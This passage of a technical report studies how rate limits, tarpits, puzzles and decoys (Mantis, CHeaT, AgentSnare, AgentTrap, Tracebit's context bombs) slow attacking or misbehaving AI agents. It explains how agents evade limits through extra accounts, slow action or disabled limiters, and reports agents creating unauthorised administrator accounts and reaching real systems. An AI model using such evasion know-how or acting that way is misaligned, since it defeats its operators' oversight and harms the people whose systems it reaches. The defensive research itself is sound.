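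A limit can't be lower than the legitimate traffic through the same exit. Suppose the machines that hold the weights also answer customers, and send them a terabyte of text a day. A thief who took over the whole connection could remove a terabyte of weights in a day, but every customer would lose service and someone would notice. If the limit were 20 per cent above normal traffic, a thief who used only the spare capacity would need five days to remove the same amount. The operator can make the theft take longer by reducing the spare capacity, at the risk of slowing customers' answers on a busy day, or by storing the weights behind a separate exit with little traffic.

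### Which harms need volume

At one megabyte a second, sending out a terabyte takes about 11.6 days, while sending out a 100-kilobyte file of passwords and keys takes a tenth of a second. The table adds two sizes in between and shows how much of each would have been sent if the operator took 65 minutes to shut the agent down after its first harmful step, as in the earlier example based on OpenAI's targets.

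| What leaves | Time at one megabyte a second | Share gone after 65 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 0.4% |
| Customer database, 50 gigabytes | 13.9 hours | 8% |
| Email archive, 1 gigabyte | 17 minutes | All |
| File of credentials, 100 kilobytes | 0.1 seconds | All |

To stop the agent from sending out the credentials within 65 minutes, the operator would have to lower the limit to about 26 bytes a second. At that speed, the agent would need more than 21 hours to send an ordinary two-megabyte report.

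The bucket formula gives a general test. Let n be the smallest number of actions or bytes that does serious harm, and T the time from the first harmful step to the shutdown. The limit prevents the harm if

n > b + rT

The limit protects the model weights well. Less than half a per cent of a model is probably of little use to anyone, so stopping the transfer after an hour prevents nearly all the harm. The limit protects the customer database less well, because every leaked record harms somebody. It reduces the damage roughly in proportion to the time it gains, and 8 per cent of customers still have their data leaked.

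Deleting a database may take only one action, so n is 1, and any bucket with a permit in it fails the test. The only way to slow such an action is to hold every request of that kind for longer than T. An operator might accept an hour's wait before any database is deleted, since deletion should rarely be urgent, but could not accept one before every command an agent runs. Throttling therefore protects against harms that require many actions but offers little protection against harms that require only one.

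Even a harm that requires high volume will still happen under a rate limit if T is long enough. OpenAI first stopped its agents' runs 22 days after the first alert, and under a limit of one megabyte a second, nearly two terabytes could have left in that time. The same limit can also delay detection, since an alarm that goes off after 10 gigabytes have left would take at least 2.8 hours to trigger. An alarm that goes off when a job has used its full allowance for ten minutes avoids this delay.

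### Getting round a limit

An agent with several identities can exceed its allowance. The Twycross and Williamson throttle could sit at a shared gateway, where it kept a separate list and queue for each source address. This was fair to the other machines behind the gateway, but a program with ten addresses would have had ten allowances. OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts during the July 2026 incident. With a limit of one action a minute per account, they could have used those accounts to take 22 actions a minute.

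The remedy is to make each action use two permits, one from the account's own bucket and one from a bucket shared by everything that the same task has started. But one busy agent can then use up the shared permits and leave the others waiting. The hierarchical token bucket, a method from network engineering, addresses this by guaranteeing each user a minimum rate and letting it borrow unused capacity up to a ceiling.

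An agent can stay below the limit by acting slowly. A program that contacts one new machine a second never triggers the virus throttle, but it can reach 86,400 machines in a day. Williamson and colleagues accepted this because other defences could deal with slow viruses. For instance, antivirus companies would have time to identify the virus and send out an update. The operator of an AI agent can't count on anyone else to identify the agent's misbehaviour, so the operator has to use that time to check for it.

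A second limit over a longer period helps. An agent limited to one action a minute can still take 1,440 a day. A daily cap of 200 rules out most of those while still allowing a busy hour or two. An agent with a legitimate need for more would have to ask a person to raise the cap. Someone also has to review what the agent has done over several days, because each step of a theft spread over that time can look harmless by itself.

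An agent may also be able to switch the limit off. The Hewlett-Packard team worried about this because Bugbear, a virus of the time, disabled firewalls and antivirus software on the machines it infected. Their two solutions were to hide the throttle on the machine or move it into the network. Hiding it is a weak defence against an agent with a command shell and time to search. A limiter on a separate machine, where the agent has no login, is much harder to tamper with.

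A rate limiter works only if all the agent's traffic passes through it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had reached the internet because an outside party's test environment was misconfigured. A limiter on the expected route would not have slowed traffic that left by another route.

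Anthropic automatically tests some of its network rules. If two machines shouldn't be able to send each other data, a test checks that they can't. An operator can test a rate limit the same way, by regularly trying to exceed it from inside the agent's environment, using each of the agent's accounts and every connection out of it.

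## Slow services, endless material and costly puzzles

A rate limit slows an agent only on routes that pass through the limiter. A tarpit sits at the other end of the connection, so it can also slow an agent that has bypassed the limiter or that runs on someone else's computers. But a tarpit works only if the agent connects to it and keeps using it.

### How LaBrea holds a connection

LaBrea, Liston's tarpit from 2001, keeps a program waiting with little effort from the defender. When traffic arrives for an address on a local network, the router sends a request to find the machine with that address. If nothing replies, the address is probably unused. The LaBrea manual describes the steps that follow.

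1. LaBrea listens for the router's question. If the router repeats it at least three seconds later and still gets no reply, LaBrea answers with an invented hardware address, and the router starts sending traffic there.
2. A worm asks to open a connection to the address, and LaBrea accepts.
3. As part of accepting, LaBrea tells the worm's computer to send no more than ten bytes at a time.
4. The worm's computer treats the connection as open and sends its first bytes. LaBrea ignores them, so the computer keeps resending them until it gives up.
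5. In a stronger setting, LaBrea signals that it is still there but has no room for more data. The worm's computer then keeps asking whether it may continue, and the connection never times out.

The netfilter project has a similar tarpit for the Linux firewall. The tarpit also ignores requests to close the connection, so the other computer sends a request to continue every 60 to 240 seconds and takes 12 to 24 minutes to time out. The tarpit stores nothing about the connections it holds, so one cheap machine can hold a great many at once.

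Leonard (2001), in *LaBrea tarpit info and URL*, forwarded Liston's release announcement to network operators. The announcement describes a small trial in which Liston ran the tarpit on 50 unused addresses, using an old PC without a hard disk. In ten minutes it received 54 connections and held them for an average of 1 minute 41 seconds, which took up about an hour and a half of the infected machines' scanning time. It held another scanner for 24 minutes, during which the scanner sent 170 bytes. Liston attributed the difference to the attackers' operating systems, since Windows NT gave up on connections much sooner than Linux. The defender therefore had little control over how long the delay lasted.

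In *MALPITY*, Walla and Rossow call a tarpit "sticky" if it blocks a program indefinitely and "slowing" if the program eventually gets free. They searched six families of malicious software for places where a tarpit could hold the program, and found 12. In one, the program read the start of a message and then waited for the rest without checking that any more was coming. A timeout turns a sticky tarpit into a slowing one, as Greenwell predicted when LaBrea came out. With the Windows settings that Walla and Rossow describe, for example, an unanswered connection attempt times out after 3 + 6 + 12 = 21 seconds.

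A tarpit also holds only the part of the program that connects to it. Malicious software usually runs several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time, and Walla and Rossow thought it unlikely that a defender could trap them all. If a worm scans with 100 threads and a tarpit catches one, the worm loses about 1 per cent of its speed. Even so, Griffioen used a single tarpit to trap thousands of devices infected with a worm, and concluded in *Could you clean up the Internet with a Pit of Tar?* that a few thousand tarpits could contain the worm.

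An operator can use the same method inside its own network. An agent has little reason to contact an address where no machine exists, so a tarpit there barely affects legitimate work. If the tarpit raises an alert on contact, all the time it holds the agent is available for the response, as the principle of timely detection requires. But in a 2001 reply to Greenwell, another administrator, Roeland Meyer, pointed out that LaBrea would ruin the security scans that administrators run on their own networks. An agent running such scans would get stuck too. And an agent that already knows the addresses it needs will never contact the tarpit.

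### Mazes for web crawlers

Unlike LaBrea, which withholds data, some tarpits supply too much of it. Nepenthes does this to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training AI models. As 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* explains, a simple crawler downloads a page, finds the links on it and downloads those pages too. Nepenthes answers each request with a page of random links that all lead back to Nepenthes. It is also designed to serve these pages very slowly.

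The maze wastes the crawler's time and can bury a site's real pages among worthless ones. Its pseudonymous creator, Aaron B, told 404 Media that crawlers had requested its pages millions of times. When someone claiming to run an AI company said that such a trap was easy to avoid, Aaron B pointed to the access logs. The logs show that many crawlers entered the maze, but not how much it slowed the crawling overall, because a large crawler downloads from many sites at once and loses only the capacity it uses on this one.

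Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, released a similar tool called AI Labyrinth in 2025. It gives suspected crawlers links that human visitors can't see, which lead to pages an AI model wrote in advance. The pages are factually accurate but unrelated to the site. Cloudflare also uses the links to detect crawlers, because hardly any person would follow several of them in a row.

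### Puzzles that are cheap to set

A mail server or website can ask every visitor to do a little work first. It can't send them all into a maze, because most are legitimate. When Juels and Brainard wrote *Client Puzzles* (1999), servers set aside memory for every connection that someone began to open, so an attacker could use up the memory by starting many connections. The paper compares this to a saboteur who shuts down a restaurant by booking every table. It proposes that a server under attack hand out a small puzzle and reserve memory only for those who solve it.

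A typical puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any number x into a scrambled value h(x) that nobody knows how to reverse. The server sends h(x) together with x, but leaves out k of the binary digits of x. The visitor has to try the 2^k possible ways of filling them in, and on average finds the right one after about

2^(k−1)

guesses. The server needs a single calculation to check the answer. At a million guesses a second, a puzzle with 20 missing digits takes half a second on average, and one with 30 takes about nine minutes. Each further digit doubles the visitor's work and adds almost nothing to the server's.

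The defender can set the amount of work exactly, but the delay also depends on the visitor's hardware. A machine that is a hundred times faster solves the nine-minute puzzle in about five seconds. Websites have had this problem with Anubis, a program that makes visitors' browsers solve a puzzle before they can see a page. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* explains that most scrapers fail because they can't run the necessary code, and that Anubis lets in any scraper that does solve the puzzle. According to Scrappey's *what is anubis firewall*, a page from a company that sells scraping tools, the software host Codeberg said in August 2025 that many scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles. By then, Anubis had given Codeberg several months of relief. Scrappey adds that purpose-built programs solve the puzzles much faster than an ordinary visitor's browser, so legitimate visitors may wait longer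 than scrapers.

More machines also help, since they can divide the guesses. The cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed a puzzle in 1996 that avoids this problem. The solver has to square a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. Every squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand machines are no faster than one. The person who set the puzzle knows the prime factors of n and can use them to find the answer much faster. A faster processor still shortens the wait, but by much less than a warehouse full of processors would for an ordinary puzzle.

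Puzzles have remained a niche defence, though people keep proposing them. *TLS Client Puzzles Extension* (Venhoek, Bokslag and colleagues, 2024) suggested adding them to TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, so that a server could make a client solve one before doing computationally heavy cryptography. Juels was again a co-author.

### What changes with a language model

Unlike a worm or a crawler, an AI agent can give up on a slow service without a programmer changing its code. It can also make other calls while it waits for the slow one.

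Suppose the software around the agent cuts off any tool call after 30 seconds, and the agent tries an unresponsive service three times before moving on. The tarpit delays the agent by a minute and a half. To delay it by half an hour, the tarpit would have to get the agent to make 60 such calls. Parallel calls shorten the delay further if the agent can continue with whichever results arrive first. Many agents can't, because their software waits for every result in a batch before calling the model again, so one stuck call delays the whole batch until that call times out.

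Not responding to an agent is therefore a weak way to trap it. Giving it a reason to continue works better, because an agent puts effort into whatever looks likely to help with its task. For example, a worm would ignore an encrypted archive labelled as a backup of administrator passwords, but an agent looking for passwords may spend an hour writing and running programs to crack it, and may then try again with a better idea.

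Reading also costs an agent more than it costs a crawler, because the model processes its whole record again at every step. If each page adds s tokens and the agent reads n pages one at a time, the model processes

s(1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1)/2

tokens of this material in total. With pages of 1,000 tokens, 100 pages amount to 100,000 tokens of text, but the model processes about five million. Providers usually charge less for text the model has recently processed, so the bill grows more slowly than this figure suggests.

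When the record fills up, the agent's software has to drop or summarise older entries, and the agent may lose track of a real weakness it found earlier. This helps a defender facing an attacking agent. Flooding an agent with text is riskier for its own operator, because the discarded material could include some of the operator's instructions, such as an order to leave certain systems alone.

### Mantis and its endless file system

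*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, an early tarpit for language-model agents. Mantis sets up decoy services that look easy to break into, such as a file server that lets anyone log in. When an attacking agent connects, Mantis hides instructions for it in the server's replies. This is a defensive use of prompt injection, the technique by which malicious web pages and documents take control of agents.

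The hidden instructions are meant either to trick the agent into giving the defender access to the attacker's own machine or to waste the agent's resources by sending it through an endless file system. Mantis creates the folders as the agent opens them, so each contains more folders to explore, and the defender needs almost no storage. The researchers reported that Mantis succeeded in more than 95 per cent of their tests.

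That figure is for models from 2024. Mantis depends on the agent obeying instructions hidden in the material it reads, and developers have since worked hard to make models ignore such instructions. More recent traps rely more on what the agent concludes for itself. Tracebit's first "context bombs", in July 2026, instead used short strings planted in fake secrets to trigger an attacking model's safety training, so that it refused to continue. Cox reported that one such string cut complete takeovers of a cloud account from 36 to 1 per cent of runs, over 152 runs with five models. The refusal stops the run instead of delaying it, and the method works only on models with this kind of safety training.

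### Tracebit's October 2026 study

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* (2026) extends the name "context bomb" to a family of traps and reports the most detailed test so far of how they affect agents. Tracebit admits to being "naturally biased", as it sells decoys and is building these techniques into its product.

The company gave agents based on seven models a low-privilege account in an Amazon cloud environment, a task to investigate and two hours to work. The environment contained real weaknesses, and the researchers defined nine objectives, such as reading protected data, running code or gaining more privileges. They tested each model in a baseline environment, with each of nine techniques separately, and with all nine together. Each model had about ten runs in each of these 11 conditions, for a total of 773. The baseline already included ordinary canaries, so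 the comparison measures what the traps added to them.

The techniques differ a good deal:

- Staged encryption leads the agent to encrypted material that it can only read by doing real cracking work.
- Request pacing slows the answers to its requests.
- Pentest report exposure plants a fake report from a penetration test, a security check in which hired experts try to break in. The report labels the real targets as canaries.
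- Grandstanding tries to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions.
- Retained-buffer recovery and lossy password recovery offer the agent something to recover. One slow recovery service adds waiting and repeated attempts.
- HTTP parser pressure, needlestack and replication complete the set.

GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote "The treadmill MUST end somewhere" in response to HTTP parser pressure. In one run, Tracebit counted 825 pages from a decoy service that GLM had recognised as effectively endless. Even an agent that works out what it is dealing with may spend a long time on it first.

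The overall fall in successful runs with all nine techniques, from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70, hides wide differences between models.

| Model | Baseline runs that reached an objective | Runs that did so with all nine techniques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | All | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | All | 3 of 10 |
| GLM 5.3 | All | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

With only ten runs per model, the success rates are imprecise. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent. But the gap between Astra and the four models in the last row is too large to be due to chance, and Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. An operator of a leading model should therefore plan around Astra's row rather than the average.

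The study's headline figures combine three effects: agents took longer to succeed, abandoned real targets, and cost more to run. Only the first two give responders more time.

### Slower success

Staged encryption, the puzzle from the earlier worked example, raised GLM 5.3's average time to a first objective from 4.0 to 31.2 minutes. This result is the clearest case of pure delay, because all ten runs still reached an objective.

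Some of the study's other averages are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Cyber, for example, failed in six of its ten runs with HTTP parser pressure, so its average time covers only the four that succeeded. After five minutes, 41 of 71 runs had succeeded at baseline and 0 of 70 with all nine techniques. These counts include every run and are more useful to a team that can stop an agent within five minutes.

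Staged encryption resembles a client puzzle, which a website can require visitors to solve before it shows them a page, except that the agent is free to skip the encrypted material. GLM could have ignored it and attacked the real weaknesses directly, as it did at baseline. The delay therefore depends on whether the agent continues to believe the material is worth reading and on how much computing power it has to crack the encryption.

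### Abandoned targets

With the fake report alone, however, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in only 2 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 baseline runs. Some of the agents accepted the report's warnings and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

Getting an agent to give up on its target is more useful than delaying it by half an hour, because responders then have as much time as they need, at least until someone restarts it or another copy tries.

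But the strongest model, Astra, reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. Perhaps the report saved Astra the work of finding the real targets, since the report had to name them to label them as canaries. A trap that stops weaker models may therefore speed up a stronger one and leave responders less time.

A fake report also misleads everyone else who reads it. An operator's legitimate agents and new employees might avoid systems they are supposed to maintain.

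### Higher cost

For the six models with complete records, Tracebit found that the average model bill per objective achieved rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10. Most of the increase came from the agents achieving fewer objectives, which left fewer to divide the bill among. The bill per run rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.9, depending on the model.

Making an attack more expensive does not in itself give defenders more time. If an agent gets a password in five minutes, defenders have the same five minutes whether it spent $1 or $20. Cost matters to attackers who, like spammers, try thousands of victims and need each attempt to pay for itself. It would hardly deter someone who wants one particular company's data when achieving an objective costs $31.

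Running up an agent's bill can stop it if its budget runs out. With all nine techniques in place, Astra's average bill rose from $5.55 to $21.77 per run. A $10 cap would have covered the average baseline run but stopped the average run with the techniques before it reached half of that $21.77. An attacker can raise its agent's cap at will, but an operator controls the cap on its own agent and could set it low enough that wasted effort stops the agent automatically.

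Without a cap, an operator whose own agent misbehaves pays for every token the agent spends in a maze and any computing power it uses for cracking. If the agent belongs to an attacker, the attacker pays instead, which benefits the defender.

### Why a long run can mislead

Astra ran for an average of 81 minutes with all nine techniques, compared with 9 minutes at baseline. The 72-minute difference may overstate how much time the traps gave responders. Tracebit notes that the runtime includes work after an agent has reached an objective, and Astra reached an objective in eight of its ten runs.

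Suppose an agent steals a key after 12 minutes and then spends 69 minutes on decoys. Its runtime is 81 minutes, but responders had only 12 to protect the key. The five-minute count shows that Astra needed more than five minutes to reach its first objective in each of these runs. Otherwise, the average runtime is weak evidence of how long the defences held.

The later work still has some value to the defender. Astra completed an average of 1.1 objectives per run with the traps and 2.4 without them, so some of the time it spent on decoys would probably otherwise have gone to further harm. It also spent less money per minute with the traps, about 27 cents compared with 62, which suggests that it passed much of the added time waiting for slow services or for cracking programs to finish.

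A short runtime can also be misleading. If an agent believes the fake report and stops after a few minutes, that is the best result the defender could hope for. An operator testing these tactics should therefore record when each harmful step happens and treat total runtime as a measure of cost.

### Tarpits for an operator's own agent

The agents in Tracebit's tests had to explore a fictional company's systems, and with no deception in place they took roughly 15 to 20 minutes to compromise the environment fully. An operator's own agent that already has the password has no reason to crack a fake archive, so it would probably be delayed less than the agents in the study.

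The operator's agent might also solve a puzzle faster, because an agent with access to a company's computing cluster can try far more passwords a second than one renting a small machine. If the operator uses puzzles at all, it should measure how long they take on the fastest hardware the agent can reach.

The operator can, however, put a slow service where the agent can't avoid it, just as mail tarpits worked better in front of a real server. If the agent needs the company's key store or package server to continue, it has to wait for a response. A tarpit used this way works much like a rate limit. Where the operator controls the agent's software, holding its tool calls is simpler and more reliable than building a trap.

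Tarpits are more useful once the operator loses that control. The operator's limiter doesn't cover a copy of the agent running on a rented server, or requests made outside the company with a stolen key. If the agent then returns to the company's network to look for more access, a service that raises an alert and then wastes the agent's time may be the only way left to slow it.

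## Fake files, credentials and systems

A decoy slows an agent only while the agent finds it more promising than the real target. In 2024 and 2025, researchers could occupy an agent with a few lines of misleading text. The leading models of 2026 mostly ignore such text. Newer designs therefore either tailor the decoy to what the agent is looking for or move the agent to a copy of the real system.

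### Decoys planted in advance

CHeaT, a free tool from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, plants misleading text where an attacking agent is likely to read it, such as log files, file names, login messages and the comments in web pages. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, describe 15 techniques for stopping, delaying or detecting an agent this way. Several of them wasted a lot of time in small tests with PentestGPT, a framework that turns a language model into an attacking agent:

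- A file server held a folder labelled as private, with 250 more folders nested inside it. In 20 trials, the agent consistently went down to the last one.
- The agent ran a command that listed more than 2,000 files. The list stayed in its record, and every later step took about 60 times as long.
- Three files each named the next as the place to find a password. OpenAI's model GPT-4o recognised the loop but went round again in case it had missed something. After eight rounds it was inventing passwords.
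- PentestGPT keeps a list of possible tasks, and one of them was obviously the best: logging in with a verified password. The researchers added irrelevant tasks until the list held about 60. By then the agent picked the right one only about a fifth of the time.

In the full test, each of 11 practice machines contained ten decoys, and PentestGPT, running GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times. It never broke into any of them. The paper presents this as a 100 per cent success rate, but the agent had never broken into four of the machines even without decoys, so only the other seven provide evidence that the decoys worked. The test also covered only one agent, running one model that was already a year old.

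The researchers tested single decoys more widely, on three agent frameworks and four models, and reported average success rates of 55 to 68 per cent. However, they counted most kinds of misinformation as successful if the false claim got into the agent's notes, even if it barely delayed the agent.

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested planted decoys again on newer models. It adapted 13 decoys from CHeaT and from Mantis, the 2024 tarpit, and planted all of them in each of 15 web applications with known critical flaws. The applications came from CVE-Bench, a public test of how well agents exploit such flaws. Four models each made three attempts on every application, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. Without decoys, at least one attempt succeeded for 29 of the 60 pairs of model and application. With all 13 decoys, the total was still 29, and each model's count was unchanged.

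The agents' logs suggested three reasons:

- Six of the decoys did not fit what the agent was trying to do at the time, so it ignored them.
- Five looked useful, but the agent disproved them with one or two checks.
- Two competed with stronger evidence. The agent had already verified a route into the real application and kept to it.

Eight of the 13 decoys led to no action, and the other five each led the agent to make one or two extra calls. Even an agent that fell for all five would have wasted at most ten calls out of 200.

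The contrast with the CHeaT results is probably due mostly to better models. Wang and colleagues also moved the decoys into web page comments and similar text, which may have weakened some designed for files or login messages. But Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had found that a decoy's location made little difference.

Planted text written in advance can still work on recent models. The fake security report in Tracebit's October 2026 study led several models, but not the strongest, to abandon real targets. The report dealt with the decision the agents were about to make, which target to attack, and they could hardly test its warnings without risking an alert. It therefore avoided at least two of the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found.

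### Decoys on the agent's path

An agent can ignore a decoy and exploit a real weakness if both are available. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small records service with a diagnostic page that leaked a real access key, and added a fake backup file and a fake internal interface. An agent running a small model read the leaked key and exported the records in six requests, without touching either decoy. Ghifiardi ran this only once in each of two versions, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

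He then put a fake key on the diagnostic page, where the real one had been. An even smaller model used the fake key in 19 of 20 runs. The agent's instructions specified where to look, which made this result more likely, but an operator can often guess where an agent will look.

Ghifiardi's experiment also tested removing the leak, a comparison that most studies of decoys lack. The agent exported the records in all 20 runs with the leak in place, in none of 20 when he removed the page, and in none of 20 when he replaced the leaked key with a fake one. Removing the leak was therefore enough to protect the records, though the fake key also provided a way to identify the client and revoke its access. An operator should fix the weaknesses it knows about, and use decoys to gain time or warning in case there are others it has missed.

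The test also produced a false alarm of a kind that operators should expect from their own agents. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the diagnostic page, used the fake key instead and lost its access. This happened in one run with a small model, but it undermines the old assumption that only intruders touch decoys, and it is a reason to make the response to such an alert reversible.

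Decoys might slow an agent that never touches one. According to a newsletter from the decoy vendor Tracebit, OpenAI recommended fake credentials at the 2026 Black Hat security conference because they leave an agent unsure whether any password it finds is safe to use: "Uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker." The 13 planted decoys did not lower the agents' success rates, but nobody had warned those agents to expect decoys.

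### How AgentSnare builds its decoy

Wang and colleagues designed AgentSnare to overcome the three weaknesses of planted decoys. It is a fake computer system that starts almost empty and grows as the agent explores it. A program in front of the real application adds hints about a maintenance login that leads to the fake system. Requests to the real application go through unchanged, so the agent can still exploit the application's flaw.

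AgentSnare keeps a ledger of every fact it has already shown the agent, and a graph of what the agent could plausibly find next, such as a settings file after logging in.

1. If the file already exists in the fake system, the virtual kernel answers from the ledger. The kernel is ordinary software that imitates an operating system, and no language model is involved at this point.
2. If the file does not exist yet, AgentSnare consults the graph. A settings file may lead to a database address and a password, but not to an unrelated way into another machine.
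3. A small language model receives the agent's command, the history of the session, the ledger, the permitted next steps and a description of the real application. It writes the contents of the file, and lists the facts that must be true for those contents to make sense, such as the existence of the database.
4. The kernel checks that the text suits the command, that the facts agree with the ledger and that the text contains no real secrets. If the text fails a check, the agent gets an error message that adds no new facts.
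5. If the text passes, the kernel adds the facts to the ledger, extends the graph and shows the agent the file.

When the agent later tries the password on the database, the kernel finds the password and the database in the ledger, so the login works. If the agent deletes a file, it stays deleted. This decoy therefore tends to pass the agent's checks, whereas a planted one often fails the first. The graph always contains a next step, and the model can adapt each file to what the agent seems to want.

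The small model is a version of Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights. The researchers trained it on simulated attacks to keep attackers inside the decoy. For each command from a simulated attacker, a larger model wrote three possible replies. The simulation then sampled four next moves by the attacker after each reply, and kept the reply that led to the most moves inside the decoy. This produced 24,807 examples from 503 simulated attacks, none of which used material from CVE-Bench.

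Both the training and the kernel seem to matter. In a separate test with a different attacking model, agents exploited 6 of 15 applications without any defence. They exploited 4 when GPT-6 Luna, a stronger general-purpose model, wrote the replies without a kernel, and 1 when it worked with the kernel. They exploited 3 when the untrained small model worked with the kernel, and none when the complete system was used. Differences of one or two applications could easily be chance, but the fall from six to zero is less likely to be.

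Unlike planted text, AgentSnare requires some computation each time the agent explores something new. The small model runs on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues estimate that using a leading commercial model instead would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per trapped agent.

### Delay, Divert and Defuse

A count of successful attacks does not show how a decoy affected the agent along the way, so Wang and colleagues introduced three further measures. Delay is the share of all tool calls that the agent spends on the decoy:

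Delay = calls to the decoy / all calls

Divert is the same share, counted only after the agent has first entered the decoy:

Divert = later calls to the decoy / all calls after the first entry

Defuse concerns the agent's claims to have finished its task, such as handing in a secret it was meant to steal:

Defuse = claims that rest on evidence from the decoy / all valid claims

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls. It enters the decoy with its 20th call and sends 50 calls there in total, including that one. Delay is 50 per cent. After the first entry, 49 of the remaining 80 calls go to the decoy, so Divert is 61 per cent. If the agent hands in four secrets and three are fakes from the decoy, Defuse is 75 per cent.

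The researchers compared AgentSnare with two other honeypots that agents can log in to. Cowrie imitates a command line with a fixed set of files and scripted replies. HoneyLLMd uses a language model to write replies based on how far the attack has progressed. All three used the same hints and kind of login, so the differences in results come mainly from what the agent found after logging in.

| Defence | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Pairs exploited, of 60 |
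|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 |
| 13 planted decoys | – | – | – | 29 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 |

AgentSnare also let no attack through against a decoy-aware agent. The zero in the table rests on the 29 of 60 pairs that the agents could exploit, because the other 31 would have survived without any defence. No successes in 29 pairs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent.

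### What 49.9 per cent Delay means

Delay is a share of tool calls, so an operator has to convert it before comparing it with a response time. Suppose an attack needs n calls to the real application, and the agent spends a share d of all its calls on the decoy. The attack then takes

n / (1 − d)

calls in total. With d at 49.9 per cent, that is almost exactly 2n, so the decoy doubles the length of the attack. Cowrie's 15.6 per cent makes the attack about 1.2 times as long, and HoneyLLMd's 28.4 per cent about 1.4 times. AgentSnare's own effect ranged from a factor of 1.6 for GPT-5.4, with a Delay of 37.7 per cent, to 2.5 for GLM-5.3, with 59.3 per cent.

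These factors apply to time only if calls to the decoy take as long as other calls. AgentSnare usually answers within about 160 milliseconds, so almost all the time the agent loses is spent thinking about the decoy rather than waiting for it. If the agent's calls to the real application include slow scans, the attack takes less than twice as long. A defender could lengthen the delay by making the decoy answer more slowly, but the agent might then go elsewhere.

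Doubling the length of an attack is a modest delay. A 14-minute attack would take 28 minutes, which is still less than half of the 65 minutes that a response under OpenAI's limits might take.

AgentSnare may have stopped every attack partly because each agent was limited to 200 calls. With half of them going to the decoy, an agent had about 100 left for the real application. An attack that needed 80 real calls would finish after about 160 calls in total, but one that needed 120 would take about 240 and reach the limit first. Without the limit, that agent might have succeeded with 40 more calls.

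The limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, all 29 successful attacks would have needed at least about 100 calls, even with three attempts at each. The false claims probably also contributed. Of the agents' 724 valid claims to have finished, 648 rested on evidence from the decoy, and an agent that believes it has succeeded has less reason to keep attacking. Its owner might discover that the secret is fake and send the agent back, but the test did not include that step.

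An outside attacker can give its agent 2,000 calls instead of 200, and the delay might then be too short to stop the attack. An operator can cap its own agent's calls, so the twofold delay could make the attack fail if the agent enters the decoy.

### Responses that build on one another

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) also leaves the real target open. It places fake addresses in a web application where ordinary users have no reason to go but an agent searching for weaknesses will probably find them. When an agent sends a request to one, a language model generates a reply based on that request, the earlier ones and the actual state of the application. The first replies reveal little. If the agent keeps probing and its requests become more specific, the replies give stronger signs that an attack would work.

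The researchers tested eight attacking frameworks, each with two models and three runs per model, on an application with one real flaw.

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| The same fake response every time | 44 |
| Responses that escalate on a fixed schedule | 43 |
| AgentTrap | 38 |

With AgentTrap, the attack success rate fell from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent. Five of the eight attacks it prevented came from two frameworks running the small model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, succeeded in eight of nine runs with AgentTrap and in all nine without a defence. The difference between AgentTrap and the fixed schedule could also be due to chance.

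AgentTrap may have had a smaller effect than AgentSnare because the real flaw was so easy to exploit. Agents succeeded 46 times out of 48, so they had little need to look elsewhere, like the agent that took the leaked key in Ghifiardi's test. In the AgentSnare study, agents exploited fewer than half of the pairs when there was no defence, and an agent that is stuck has more reason to follow a hint.

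The unchanging fake response prevented few attacks, but Wang, Yu and Sun found that it made the agents use more time and tokens. AgentTrap did not always make them use more, because its purpose was to redirect agents rather than keep them busy. A defender who needs a few extra minutes might therefore be better off with the unchanging response.

### Moving the agent to a copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap protect the real target only as long as the agent chooses the decoy instead. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes that choice by sending everything an identified attacker does to an isolated copy of the application.

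Before any attack, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attack is likely. A second agent uses the list to design fake pages, fake addresses, hints and fake credentials. The preparation costs a little over $2 and takes 7 to 16 minutes for a typical application.

During an attack, a router decides where each request goes. It is ordinary code and uses no language model.

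1. Every client starts as normal, and its requests go to the real application.
2. A request that looks like a known kind of attack, or a burst of requests for pages that don't exist, makes the client a suspect. Its requests still go to the real application.
3. If the client uses a fake credential, opens a decoy or attacks one of the predicted places, the router treats it as a confirmed attacker.
4. From then on, every new request from that client goes to the copy, which has its own network, storage and fake secret. The router never moves a client back.

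The router also delays deceptive answers by two to four seconds. But the copy would protect the real application even without the delay, because a successful attack hits only the copy.

Roh and colleagues used all 40 critical CVE-Bench tasks and 20 new ones they built. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies used in real intrusions in 2026. ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

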